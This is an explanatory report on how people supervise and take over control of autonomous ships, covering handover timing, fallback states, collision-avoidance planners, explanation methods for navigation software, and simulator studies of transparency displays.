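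The comparison of gamers and navigators doesn't show that seafaring experience is unimportant. Eleven of the 16 navigators held Norway's highest class of certificate, but the task was to move a small, slow ferry with a joystick, which gave them little chance to use their experience. A large ship takes far longer to respond to the helm, and its operator has to anticipate that delay.

Tests on real vessels are at an earlier stage. *Foundation models on the bridge* describes a trial in Trondheim harbour in which five people overrode a real autonomous vessel while imagining that they were responsible for ten ferries. The researchers used interviews to explore awareness, workload and trust, so the trial served to improve the design rather than to measure how fast people respond.

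### Calling somebody to the bridge

If the person who has to act is elsewhere on the ship, the time available must also cover the walk to the bridge. The survey in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* used a junior officer calling the captain to the bridge as a stand-in for a call from an autonomous ship. The captain arrives without having followed events, much as someone called by an autonomous ship would. Forty-seven qualified masters estimated how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions.

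The average estimate was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 and 30 minutes. Experience had almost no correlation with the estimates.

In the head-on example, a captain who needs 2.9 minutes, and then another minute to decide, give the order and get the ship turning, would begin the turn at 1.05 miles, which is closer than the owner's limit allows. Nine of the 47 gave five minutes, and a captain who needed that long plus the extra minute would begin the turn at the moment of collision.

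The masters also recalled their most recent and most stressful emergencies. In the most recent, they needed 3.2 minutes on average and had 10.3 available; in the most stressful, they needed 3.1 and had 8.1. They took about as long when they had less time, perhaps because a master hurries to the bridge anyway and learns how urgent the problem is only on arrival. The most stressful calls were most often about avoiding a collision. Masters have resolved many such encounters, so the researchers suspect that junior officers had called them too late.

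These are recollections, and people may remember themselves as quicker than they were. The captains also had the advantage of an officer on the bridge who could explain the situation. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains rated that officer's briefing as effective. Only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages, and 11 called them ineffective. On an unmanned bridge, there would be no officer to give a briefing, so whoever took control would have to rely on the alarms and messages.

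The German project B ZERO tried to determine what should replace the briefing. It aimed to build a system that could navigate for up to eight hours with nobody on the bridge. For *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch*, Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz interviewed four officers about how they relieve each other and call the captain, then adapted those procedures with the system's developers.

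An officer can see from the voyage plan when an expected handover is coming, for instance when the ship nears shallow water. The procedure follows the same pattern as an ordinary change of watch. The officer waits until any manoeuvre in progress is finished, then logs in, confirms fitness for duty, reads the captain's orders, reviews the ship and the traffic, and finally takes control.

In an unexpected handover, the officer looks at a short summary, logs in and takes control almost at once. The system then shows the dangerous vessel, nearby hazards, the room available, the weather and a recommended manoeuvre. Paperwork is left until the danger is over.

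Taking control early saves time in a crisis, but it means the officer is in command before understanding most of the situation, which reverses the order in the MASS Code. The shorter procedure also drops the check that the officer is fit to take over, although officers called without notice are the most likely to have just woken up. Even for expected handovers, Hochgeschurz and colleagues had not settled how a machine would carry out this check, which today the officer going off watch does by looking at the one coming on.

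### A system that warns and then waits

Another option is for the software to keep control, announce what it plans to do and give the person a short time to object. Norwegian researchers published a simulator test of this arrangement in 2024. Seven second-year deck officers each faced the same eight situations on an 80-metre container vessel, based on real traffic in a fjord three to four miles wide. Each time officers were called to the bridge, they found a chart showing the original route and the system's proposed detour. The ship would begin the detour in one to two minutes unless they intervened.

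Some proposals were sound and others were dangerous or poor. Three experts had judged beforehand whether each one needed an intervention, so the researchers could count how often officers left a bad proposal alone and how often they interfered with a good one. Both counts matter because an officer who overrides every proposal will never miss a bad one.

The officers did well in simple traffic and worse in complex traffic, where they also differed widely. One intervened in seven of the eight situations and another in only two. In one situation, all seven officers correctly intervened. In another, five overrode a plan that the experts considered safe, and two of them brought their ship dangerously close to another vessel. Interviews showed that neither had noticed the danger, so a person who takes control can create a danger and still think the takeover went well.

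The waiting period didn't always serve its purpose. The quickest intervention came after 15 seconds, when the officer could have taken at least 45 more to think. Several officers who interfered with good plans said they agreed with the manoeuvre but wanted it to start sooner, as a careful officer might when giving way. A button to start the planned manoeuvre immediately would have let them do this without taking control of the ship.

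The researchers chose a warning of one to two minutes as a compromise, because predictions further ahead would have been less reliable. They didn't compare different warning times, so the results don't show whether a third minute would have helped. The officers were also new to the system and met one difficult situation after another, unlike a supervisor on a quiet passage.

### Bringing an operator up to speed

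Porathe's proposal also leaves the software in control, but focuses on the orientation step. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, he describes a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop display", a window that opens with the alarm so the operator doesn't have to search through many screens. It is meant to summarise the situation, show how the system interprets it and plans to resolve it, and offer simple ways to intervene.

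A later sketch by Porathe shows how this might look. An orange border means that the alarm is a warning and needs no manual action. An icon shows another ship on the port bow, drawn from the viewpoint of an officer on the bridge. Other symbols show the weather, the visibility and whether it is dark. A shrinking red pie chart shows how much time remains before the ship carries out its own plan, and the operator can click on an alternative.

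If the operator doesn't answer before the countdown ends, the ship acts anyway and the silence counts as consent, whereas in an ordinary handover a late operator leaves the ship without a decision. Porathe intends the display for decisions one to ten minutes ahead, and thinks the software should take full responsibility for anything faster. He also wants the system never to hand a ship to an unprepared operator, but accepts that this can't always work because some situations will be unforeseen.

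Porathe acknowledges that the display can show the right information only if the system has diagnosed the problem correctly. If the diagnosis is wrong, the operator loses time on irrelevant facts, and if the system hasn't detected the problem, no window opens. The display could shorten a handover, but it wouldn't help an operator who has to spot the danger unaided. Porathe developed the idea at his desk during the pandemic, without testing it on users, so nobody yet knows how many seconds it would save.

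Porathe's second proposal is to run an exact copy of the ship's decision software in the control room and feed it the same information, to keep the operator oriented when the data link fails. Both copies should reach the same decisions, so the one ashore could go on showing what the ship is probably doing. It might still receive AIS reports relayed by other vessels and coastal radio stations.

The copy gives the operator no control during the outage, when the ship makes every decision, but it could save the operator time in getting oriented again when the picture returns. It works rather like dead reckoning and can go wrong in the same way. If a boat without AIS appears after the link drops, the ship may turn to avoid it while the copy continues straight ahead. At 15 knots, a ship covers a quarter of a mile in one minute, so the two can soon be far apart. Porathe therefore limits the idea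 to short interruptions. Designers would also have to mark the simulated picture clearly, or an operator could trust it as the officers of the Royal Majesty trusted their chart.

### Why control comes back at a bad moment

Bainbridge's warning that automation leaves people the hardest tasks applies to handovers. Software that can follow a route, avoid one ship and slow down for a second ship will do all of that without the operator. It alerts the operator when there is a third ship, or when fog blocks the cameras' view.

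The machine's earlier actions can also rule out the easy solutions before an operator takes over. In the NTNU experiment, the ferry correctly stopped for the first boat, but this left it in front of the second. The operator then had only seconds to move a stationary ferry, whereas someone who had been steering from the start might have seen both boats and waited before setting out.

The condition that defeats the automation often makes manual control harder too. Porathe's example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked all three of the aircraft's speed sensors, and the automatic flight system handed control to a relatively inexperienced pilot. The crew had to fly by hand, at night and near storms, without the speed readings that the computer had also lost. At sea, heavy rain can clutter the radar and obscure the cameras at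 the same time, so the remote operator is called on to help just when they can see least of the ship's surroundings.

An average response time is a poor guide to handovers of this kind. The captains' three minutes and the canal operators' 60 seconds apply to people with working instruments, but designers need a figure for when some instruments have failed. Expected handovers are easier to get right because the company can schedule them before the ship reaches difficult water.

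### When stopping makes things worse

A fallback state is meant to give the operator more time to get ready. How much it helps depends on the traffic.

In the head-on example, slowing down gains little time. Even if the autonomous ship could drop from 15 knots to 7.5 the instant the alarm sounded, the two ships would take 4 minutes to close from 3 miles to 1.5, instead of 3. A real ship would take time to lose that speed, so the gain would be smaller. An early turn to starboard would do more for safety, but it is a manoeuvre in traffic, which the system may need help with.

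Stopping an autonomous ship in a traffic lane gives its remote operator time to think, but can leave other ships less time to react. Suppose the ship is doing 12 knots and a 15-knot ship is 3 miles behind it. The second ship is catching up at 3 knots, so its officer has an hour to plan how to overtake. If the first ship stops, the officer has only about 12 minutes to avoid it.

Under the MUNIN project's plan, a ship that lost its data link would stop. Porathe later argued that stopping is not always wise. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 miles, he would let the ship continue for a while in case the connection returned. In a busy lane in the English Channel, he would have it check for vessels coming up on its starboard quarter, leave the lane, and only then anchor or hold position, while broadcasting recorded messages and hoisting signals.

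Leaving the lane is a sound plan if the link is the only thing that has failed, because the ship can still detect traffic and steer. But if the ship needs help because its detection system is unreliable, leaving the lane means crossing in front of traffic it might not have detected. Stopping carries a different risk, so the choice of fallback state has to depend on what has failed as well as on where the ship is.

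A fallback that protects one part of the ship can endanger the rest. On 23 March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky was off the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people aboard, in winds of about 50 knots and 15-metre waves. According to Porathe's reconstruction from interim findings, the oil in its diesel generators was low and sloshing, which set off low-pressure alarms. The automation shut down the generators to prevent damage to them. The first alarm of the afternoon came at 13:37, and by 13:58 the ship had no power or propulsion. It drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the crew restored power roughly half an hour later.

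Sheltered water was only half an hour away. Porathe argues that the system should have let the crew choose to delay the shutdown and risk the engines. It seems right that the crew should have that authority, since a damaged engine is a smaller loss than a ship on the rocks. But the crew could restart the generators only because they were in working order, and nobody knows whether they would have lasted another half hour without enough oil. To make that choice, an operator would have needed to know the oil pressure, the distance to shelter and the rate of drift, all within the few minutes before the automation acted.

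## What does an operator need to know about the machine's intentions?

Like the Viking Sky's crew, a person supervising an autonomous navigation system needs to know what the system is about to do, and why, early enough to intervene.

Machine intent here means what the navigation software has computed and how its designers have set it to respond. An autonomous ship doesn't need a mind to have intent in this sense. Machine intent has five parts, which the earlier crossing encounter can illustrate. In that encounter, a ship heading north at 12 knots must give way to another coming from starboard at 9 knots, and the two will pass half a mile apart in 24 minutes if neither turns.

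| Part of machine intent | What it might be in the crossing encounter |
|---|---|
| Planned path | Hold north for 12 minutes, turn 45 degrees to starboard, and pass 0.9 miles behind the other ship |
| Objective | Stay at least three-quarters of a mile from the other ship without a needlessly large detour |
| Rule applied | Crossing, with this ship giving way |
| Prediction | The other ship continues west at 9 knots |
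| What would change the plan | The other ship turns or slows, or a boat appears in the water to starboard |

### Why position and course are not enough

Suppose the supervisor's screen shows only the ship's position, course and speed, and the supervisor has spotted another ship on a camera. For the first 12 minutes the screen shows the supervisor's ship going north at 12 knots, which it would do in any of three situations. The software may be tracking the other ship and due to turn when the two are 3 miles apart. Rain clutter may have hidden the radar echo, so that the software has missed the other ship. Or the software may be tracking the other ship but not be going to turn, because its designers set half a mile as an acceptable distance.

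The supervisor should do something different in each case. If a turn is coming, the supervisor should leave the ship alone. If the software has missed the other vessel, the supervisor should take over. If the software has accepted half a mile, somebody has to judge whether that distance is enough.

The supervisor could wait to see whether the autonomous ship turns, but the ships are closing at a quarter of a mile a minute. A supervisor who doesn't know that the turn is due at 3 miles can't tell when it is overdue. Taking over early would be safe enough here, but a supervisor who did so in every encounter would be steering the ship instead of supervising it.

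The ambiguity lasts longer if the other ship approaches from port. The autonomous ship must then keep its course and speed, so the operator cannot tell from its movement whether the system has detected the other ship. This may not become clear until the other ship has failed to give way and the two are already close.

Two small additions to the screen, neither of which the MASS Code calls for, would let the operator tell these cases apart. If the software marked every vessel it was tracking, an operator who saw an unmarked ship on the camera would know at once that the software had missed it. A label giving the time of the next planned turn would distinguish a late turn from no turn.

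### Showing what, and showing why

In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Mica Endsley, who set out the three levels of situation awareness, distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency is information about the present and near future, which directly supports a supervisor's situation awareness. Explainability is mostly about the past, and it builds the supervisor's general understanding of how the system behaves. In the crossing encounter, the marks on tracked vessels, their predicted courses and the line of the planned turn provide transparency, while an account of why the ship will turn to starboard and pass behind the other vessel is part of explainability.

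An explanation takes longer to absorb than a live display. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American review written largely with military operations in mind, argues that people under time pressure will rely on the display because they have little attention to spare for reasons. Explanations will mainly help them understand the system better next time, unless they have time to study one before deciding. Collision avoidance at sea sometimes allows that time. An operator with 12 minutes before a planned turn can read a sentence about it, but one who gets an alarm 3 minutes before the last safe moment to act probably shouldn't try.

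Definitions of transparency differ. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, by Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, uses the term to cover what the system is doing, what it will do next and why. An experiment that tests "transparency" may therefore include some explanation.

### Transparency in layers

Showing everything the software has computed would overwhelm the supervisor with symbols. Van de Merwe, a researcher at the classification society DNV, worked out with colleagues what to show first. They began by observing and interviewing 11 navigators to establish what navigators need to know, according to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. They then sorted that information by the stage of processing it came from.

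*Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (van de Merwe, 2023) adapts the stages for ships, and the adapted stages closely match the MASS Code's four kinds of control action. The first three stages (detection, analysis and decision) each supply a layer of information for the display.

The layers appear in reverse order. Van de Merwe and colleagues reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all, and only then how it reached its answer. Their example is a radar screen during a head-on encounter:

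- The decision layer draws the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, in three steps of six. It shows that a 12-degree turn to starboard is about to begin, and the letters "GW" mean that the ship will give way.
- The analysis layer colours the ship on a collision course red, and colours another vessel orange because the system has taken it into account in planning the turn. Labels give the type of encounter and of vessel, and a ring around the autonomous ship shows where it has room to manoeuvre.
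- The detection layer marks every object the system has found, with its classification, and adds the status of the sensors.

Another group took a similar approach in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, with layers made of labels, diagrams and simulations. Some strengths and weaknesses of such displays are clear from their design, but finding out how well people supervise with them requires experiments.

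Showing the decision first works well when the system has detected every vessel, but badly when it has missed one, as in the crossing encounter. The decision layer would show a straight track with no planned manoeuvre, just as it would if the system had judged the crossing safe. The analysis layer would have nothing to highlight. Only the missing mark in the detection layer would reveal the failure, and that layer comes last. A designer could avoid this by keeping a small mark on every detected vessel at all times and showing the rest of the detection layer on demand.

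Even then, a supervisor needs some other view of the sea to notice that a mark is missing from the display, as Øie and colleagues' advice on backup lookouts implies. The supervisor also needs a way to act on what the display shows. Citing Endsley, Van de Merwe warns in 2023 slides that transparency has limited effect without any means of control.

The layers show the planned path, the rule and, if the display includes them, other ships' predicted tracks. They give less information about the objective, or about why the system preferred one safe path to another. To add that information, a designer has to look at how the software chooses between paths.

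### How a planner chooses a turn

One widely used design works by trial and error in a simulation. Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro described the original version in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*. The system takes as input the ship's planned route, the positions and velocities of other vessels, the chart, and estimates of wind and current. It then goes through the following steps.

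1. **List the options.** The planner considers 13 changes of course, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15. It combines each with four engine orders: keep speed, slow ahead, stop and full astern. That gives 52 candidates, one of which is to carry on as planned.
2. **Predict each path.** A mathematical model of the ship simulates where each candidate would take it, allowing for how slowly it turns. In the simplest version, every other vessel carries on in a straight line at its present speed.
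3. **Score each path.** The planner calculates costs for collision risk, breaking the COLREGs, leaving the planned course and speed, and running aground.
4. **Pick the lowest total.** The autopilot receives the winning course and engine order.
5. **Start again.** About five seconds later, the planner repeats the whole process with new sensor data.

The risk score for another vessel at a given moment in the simulation is zero if the vessel is beyond a chosen safe distance. Inside that distance, with the settings that Johansen and colleagues call typical, it is:

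risk = (1 / time until that moment) × (safe distance / predicted distance)⁴

Halving the predicted distance therefore makes the risk 16 times greater, and a danger 2 minutes away counts five times as much as an equal danger 10 minutes away. The planner multiplies this risk by a factor that grows with the square of the two vessels' relative speed, since a faster collision does more damage. It then adds a penalty if the path breaks a rule at that moment. The planner keeps only the worst result for each candidate, across all vessels and moments, and adds penalties for deviation and grounding.

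The planner also calculates the "rule applied". It treats an encounter as head-on if the other ship is close and roughly ahead, and the two courses are within 22.5 degrees of opposite. It then penalises any path that leaves the other ship on the starboard side, because ships meeting head-on should pass port to port. An officer would probably agree with the result in most encounters, but the software applies a fixed cutoff even in cases an officer would consider doubtful.

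The planner's definition of "close" can produce surprising behaviour. In one of the simulated head-on encounters, the other ship was far enough away that the planner did not yet apply the collision rules. The planner turned its own ship to port, which kept it nearer its route and away from shallow water. A supervisor who saw only the turn would have good reason to suspect a fault. Knowing that the planner had not applied the head-on rule would explain the turn, though the supervisor might still object to it.

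### Why this turn and not another?

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. An officer who asks why the ship is turning to starboard may want to know why it isn't turning to port, or why it is turning at all. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* to produce short explanations from a planner of the kind just described. Their planner adds up seven penalties, including those for collision risk, breaches of the COLREGs, departures from the planned course and speed, and changes from what the ship was doing before.

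The method compares the planner's chosen path, called the "fact", with two alternatives, called "foils". One foil is always the original route. The other has a feature an officer might expect, such as a turn to port or a lower speed. Several candidates usually share that feature, so the method uses the one with the lowest total cost. If the feature is a port turn, for example, the method compares the chosen path with the best available port turn rather than an absurd one.

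The software then subtracts the costs one by one. It sets aside every cost on which the chosen path is no better than the foil. Of those that remain, it picks the one with the largest difference:

reason = the cost for which (foil's cost − chosen path's cost) is largest

A raw cost would mean little to an officer, so the software expresses collision risk as a CPA in metres or miles, a rule-breaking cost as the number of the rule, and a deviation as a change of course in degrees. A template then turns the result into a sentence.

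Take an invented head-on encounter with three costs.

| Path | Collision risk | Rule-breaking | Deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to starboard | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Keep the original course | 40 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Turn to port | 6 | 20 | 4 | 30 |

The planner chooses the starboard turn because it has the lowest total. The turn scores 38 lower than the original course on collision risk and 5 lower on rule-breaking, but 6 higher on deviation. Collision risk improves most, so the screen might display "Turning to starboard gives a CPA of 0.8 miles. The original course gives 0.1 miles."

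The starboard turn is better than the port turn by only 4 on collision risk but by 20 on rule-breaking, so the explanation changes to "Turning to starboard complies with Rule 14 (head-on). Turning to port does not." Both explanations are for the same turn, but they give different reasons because they answer different questions.

Jose and colleagues also wanted to explain the turn before it happened. Their software simulates the encounter in five-second steps, calling the planner at each step, until the planner first departs from the route, and then explains that future decision. It stops earlier if the prediction becomes too unreliable. In the crossing encounter, predicting the turn 12 minutes ahead would take 144 steps, all assuming that the other ship did nothing unexpected.

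This explanation suits a supervisor because it gives the objective behind a manoeuvre in one or two lines. Unlike many explanations of AI, it is also faithful to the planner, because it compares the same numbers the planner used to choose the turn. Most of its weaknesses come from what those numbers leave out.

### The designer's weights

The costs in the table already include the designer's view of how much each factor matters. If the designer had given rule-breaking a tenth of its current weight, the port turn would cost 6 + 2 + 4 = 12, and the starboard turn would still have the lower total, at 8. But the starboard turn's largest advantage would now be on collision risk, at 4 points, compared with 2 on rule-breaking. The ship would make the same turn, but the screen would show a different reason for it.

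Different weights can also change the turn. For example, a company that cares a great deal about its timetable might give rule-breaking a tenth of its original weight and deviation four times its original weight.

| Path | Collision risk | Rule-breaking | Deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to starboard | 2 | 0 | 24 | 26 |
| Keep the original course | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 40.5 |
| Turn to port | 6 | 2 | 16 | 24 |

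The ship now turns to port. If the operator asks why it didn't turn to starboard, the answer is that turning to port keeps the ship closer to its route, because deviation is the only measure on which the port turn is better. This answer is true, but it omits the two things an operator would most want to know, which are that the port turn has three times the collision risk and breaks the head-on rule.

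The method causes this omission by definition, because it discards every criterion on which the chosen path is worse. This did little harm in the first table, where the officer missed only that the starboard turn made a longer detour. A designer could reduce the problem by always adding the largest disadvantage, as in "Closer to the route, but breaks Rule 14." The sentence would take a second longer to read and would have exposed the timetable company's settings immediately.

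Johansen and colleagues call the choice of weights "critically important" and say that it should take account of economic, ethical and legal considerations as well as the COLREGs. They also found tuning slow, because the settings affect one another. An operator can't review all this during an encounter, so somebody needs to check the weights before the ship sails by running the planner through many encounters and looking for turns that a competent officer would refuse to make.

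It also matters which alternative, or foil, an explanation compares with the ship's chosen action. An operator who is wondering about slowing down learns little from an explanation of why the ship isn't turning to port. Jose and colleagues picked the alternatives by hand for each test encounter, but three of the four officers who tried the display would have preferred to choose their own.

Changing the weights or foils doesn't help when the system fails to detect a vessel. The planner assigns no collision risk to an undetected vessel, so the original course looks safe. The explanation appears only when the planner is about to leave its route, so the supervisor would get none. Jose and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by giving the software the exact positions of the other vessels. A real control room would still need the marks on detected vessels and the independent view of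 the sea alongside any explanation.

### A displayed path is not a promise

The planner recalculates its plan every five seconds, or 144 times in the 12 minutes before the turn in the crossing encounter. The line on the screen shows what the ship will do if the other vessels behave as predicted and nothing new appears. An operator who treats this line as a fixed plan may stop watching too early.

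In one of Johansen and colleagues' simulations, the ship turned to port to pass a scattered group of vessels, then turned to starboard when one of them moved across its intended path. In another simulation, a faster vessel was overtaking the ship while others crossed from starboard. The basic version of the planner would have made several course changes, which the researchers called very unpredictable. A version that also considered how the other ships might follow the COLREGs slowed down and then made a single turn.

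The line can mislead even when nothing changes. In the basic design, each candidate holds one change of course and one engine order for the whole prediction. The ship is unlikely to follow such a path to the end, because the planner will normally bring it back towards its route once the danger has passed. Jose and colleagues added a return to the route to make the predictions more realistic, but they still describe the paths as immediate decision steps, not long-term manoeuvres.

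Designers can make the plan steadier by adding a penalty for changing it. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) describes such a penalty, called a "transitional cost", in another planner, which switches to a new manoeuvre only when that reduces the other costs by more than the penalty. Suppose a ship is making a 45-degree turn with a cost of 8, and the other vessel has moved so that a 30-degree turn would cost 7. A switching penalty of 2 raises the cost of the smaller turn to 9, so the ship continues its 45-degree turn.

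A ship that keeps to a manoeuvre once it has begun is easier to predict for everyone who needs to, including the officers of nearby vessels. However, the ship sometimes stays on a path that its software would not select if it were planning from scratch. If the operator then asks why the ship isn't making the smaller turn, the only explanation the contrastive method can provide is that the ship is already making the larger one.

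Of the parts of machine intent, these displays show least well what would change the plan. That information is easy to get from a planner of this kind. Johansen and colleagues tested their design by rerunning it with each vessel's speed altered by 1 metre per second and its direction by 3 degrees, so that the planner would choose a more cautious manoeuvre. An operator could use the same runs to judge how firm a plan is. If the planner chooses the starboard turn in every run, that choice will probably hold through small unexpected changes. If a 3-degree change in the other ship's course makes the planner stop the ship instead, the operator should know that before relying on the turn.

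### Controllers with no list of costs

Everything so far depends on software that scores its options. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) contrasts such model-based methods with learning-based ones, which learn from data or simulated encounters how to avoid collisions. In reinforcement learning, a neural network tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually adjusts to collect more reward. The designer chooses the rewards, which resemble the planner's costs. But at sea, a typical trained network takes in numbers describing the situation and outputs a rudder angle without comparing 52 paths, so there are no path costs to subtract from one another.

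One way to explain such a network is to build a simpler model that imitates it. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, did this for a network that had learned to dock a simulated vessel. They wanted explanations in real time and considered some popular methods too slow, including SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output.

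A linear model tree first sorts the situation with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the vessel is within 50 metres of its berth. Each route through the questions leads to a formula that multiplies every input by a fixed number and adds up the results, so the operator can see how much each input contributed. The tree runs beside the network, which keeps control of the vessel.

Suppose that near the quay the tree's formula is:

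braking force = 8 + 10 × speed − 0.2 × distance to the berth

At 1 metre per second and 20 metres from the berth, this gives 8 + 10 − 4 = 14 kilonewtons. The screen could report that the vessel is braking mainly because of its speed. If the network has ordered about 14 kilonewtons, the explanation looks convincing.

Now suppose a moored boat is close by, in a part of the harbour that rarely appeared in the data used to build the tree. The network outputs 40 kilonewtons because of the boat. The tree still outputs 14, and the screen still shows speed as the reason the vessel is braking. This explanation describes the tree accurately but doesn't give the network's reason for braking. A tree has the least data to learn from in unusual situations, which is also when an operator is most likely to want an explanation.

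In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) built trees that imitate the agent's neural network more closely. Earlier trees needed repeated extra sampling from regions they imitated poorly. Fixing the order in which the tree considers its inputs made it more accurate and quicker to build, without that sampling. The tree is still an approximation, and as it grows to imitate the network more closely, it soon becomes too large for anyone to read as a whole.

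A designer could at least compare the two outputs continuously and withhold the explanation when they disagree. This would catch the case of the moored boat, but not a tree that matches the network's output for the wrong reason. A vessel normally slows as it nears its berth, so speed and distance fall together. The tree might attribute the braking to speed when the network is responding to distance, and their outputs would agree until the vessel came in unusually fast.

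*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers two studies that compared SHAP with linear model trees, both of which are methods for explaining what a neural network is doing. Both studies found the trees faster, and one suggested that the two methods capture similar relationships between the inputs. This agreement is only modest reassurance, because both methods could make the same mistake about the network.

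Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, instead built some of the explanation into the learned system. During training, one network chooses the rudder angle and a second estimates how much future reward that choice will bring. They split this estimate into separate values for reaching the next waypoint and for avoiding each nearby ship. A low value for a ship marks it as dangerous. The steering network also divides its "attention" among the ships, giving each a weight that determines how strongly it influences the rudder.

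The attention shares always add up to 100%, so a ship can get a large share even when it poses little risk. In one simulated encounter, the autonomous ship had passed all the dangerous vessels, and nearly all the attention went to a low-risk ship it had overtaken. If only one other ship is in range, it gets 100% however harmless it is. An operator who took a high share to mean danger would look for a threat that wasn't there. Yoshioka and Hashimoto therefore multiplied each ship's attention by its danger value and called the product "intention".

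They also tried a second measure, which compares the estimated reward for the chosen rudder angle with that for going straight. If turning right raises the estimated reward for avoiding ships and lowers the one for reaching the waypoint, the turn is presumably for safety. They warn that such interpretations may not match the system's real intention. One reason for caution is that the estimates come from the second network, while the first one steers.

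The two measures rose together at about 600 seconds when applied to the same encounter, but followed different trends between 200 and 500 seconds. During those five minutes, an operator would have learned different things about the ship's intentions depending on which measure the designer had chosen to display.

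## Does showing the machine's reasoning improve oversight?

A display of the ship's planned actions is worth having only if it helps people supervise better. Researchers have begun to test this, and their findings depend heavily on what they measured.

Suppose the screen in the crossing encounter shows that the ship will turn to starboard in 12 minutes to pass behind the other vessel. The officer may like this explanation, and may also understand the system better and be able to say when the turn will start and which vessel it is meant to avoid. If the software has missed a small boat to starboard, the officer may notice the error, and then may or may not intervene while there is still room to turn.

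An explanation can lead to one of these outcomes (liking, understanding, detecting errors and intervening in time) without leading to the next. An officer who likes a clear explanation of a bad plan may be less inclined to question it, and an officer who needs two minutes of reading to spot the missing boat may be too late to intervene.

### Understanding the plan

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested layered displays with 34 navigators. The navigators had to interpret what an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. Van de Merwe and colleagues had designed such situations in earlier work to reflect the variety of real encounters. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed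 of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

Greater transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. Complex traffic lowered awareness, raised workload and slowed navigators down whichever display they had, except that transparency cancelled the effect of traffic on comprehension, the second level of situation awareness. Navigators could therefore follow the system's reasoning even in complicated encounters.

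Navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and what it was about to do when the screen showed its reasoning. In the head-on encounter with a three-minute limit, the operator had only 15 seconds to spare. An operator who spent an extra 20 seconds reading the reasons would be better informed but would start the turn late. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to take care before using such displays where time is critical.

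This is good evidence about understanding, because the participants were navigators and the team varied the display and the traffic separately. The result was partly to be expected, since people follow a system's reasoning better when they can see it. The experiment measured awareness, workload and speed of comprehension, so it does not show whether a navigator who understood a bad plan would have stopped it.

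Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues came closer to that question in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, which tested their layered display on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. They measured situation awareness with SAGAT, a method that freezes the simulation to ask participants questions, and also asked how satisfied participants were. Participants preferred the layers that helped with projection, the third level of awareness. However, the layers did not improve awareness evenly across the three levels, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decisions.

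A slide in Madsen's *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (2024) lists better performance with the layers and describes the system's own projection as the most important information. It also includes the ambiguous phrase "refrain from intervention when necessary". Given the published finding on passivity, the phrase most naturally means that officers held back when they should have acted.

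A better view of what the ship will do might make an officer passive because the problem looks solved once the screen shows a line curving safely behind the other ship. The planner may still redraw that line five seconds later. Some of the passivity may also have been sensible, because an officer who can see that the turn is coming has less reason to interfere.

### Liking the explanation

Jose and colleagues tested their contrastive explanations, which compare the chosen turn with an alternative, on four experienced deck officers who held or had once held management-level certificates. The officers watched recordings of four encounters in calm weather on a ferry route. Two involved one other ship, and one involved two ships approaching head-on. In the remaining encounter, the officers' ship had to give way to one ship, while another should give way to it. The officers could pause and rewind,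 though the researchers reminded them that time was short. They then accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre on paper.

| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 1, one ship | 4 | 0 |
| Trial 2, one ship | 4 | 0 |
| Trial 3, two ships head-on | 1 | 3 |
| Trial 4, two crossing ships | 3 | 1 |

*Decisions of the four officers, from Jose and colleagues.*

Afterwards the officers rated the explanations from 0 to 10 on six questions. They found the explanations useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare with the proposal. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide whether to accept the proposal, which is the decision a supervisor has to make. This may be partly because the screen lacked the radar plotting tools, full electronic chart and camera view that an officer would normally consult.

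The participants' answers about reacting quickly suggested extra workload, but the researchers did not measure workload separately. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the drawn path was enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

In the third encounter, three officers declined the manoeuvre because they wanted to talk to the other ships and then choose a path that would break one of the COLREGs. An explanation can help an officer understand why the planner chose one path over another, but this planner could not call the other ships. The officers may have understood its reasoning and still found it incomplete. One participant, however, said the alternatives had helped in deciding to accept the manoeuvre.

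The refusals in that encounter don't show whether the explanations failed or helped the officers stay vigilant. Jose and colleagues had not planted a mistake for the officers to find, so a refusal doesn't show that anyone detected an error. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations changed any decisions.

Jose and colleagues caution that the good ratings may partly reflect novelty. The simulated vessel was an 8-metre boat that could reach 34 knots and could recover from a poor choice much faster than a cargo ship can. One officer thought comparing paths would be more valuable on a large, slow vessel, where each choice has greater consequences.

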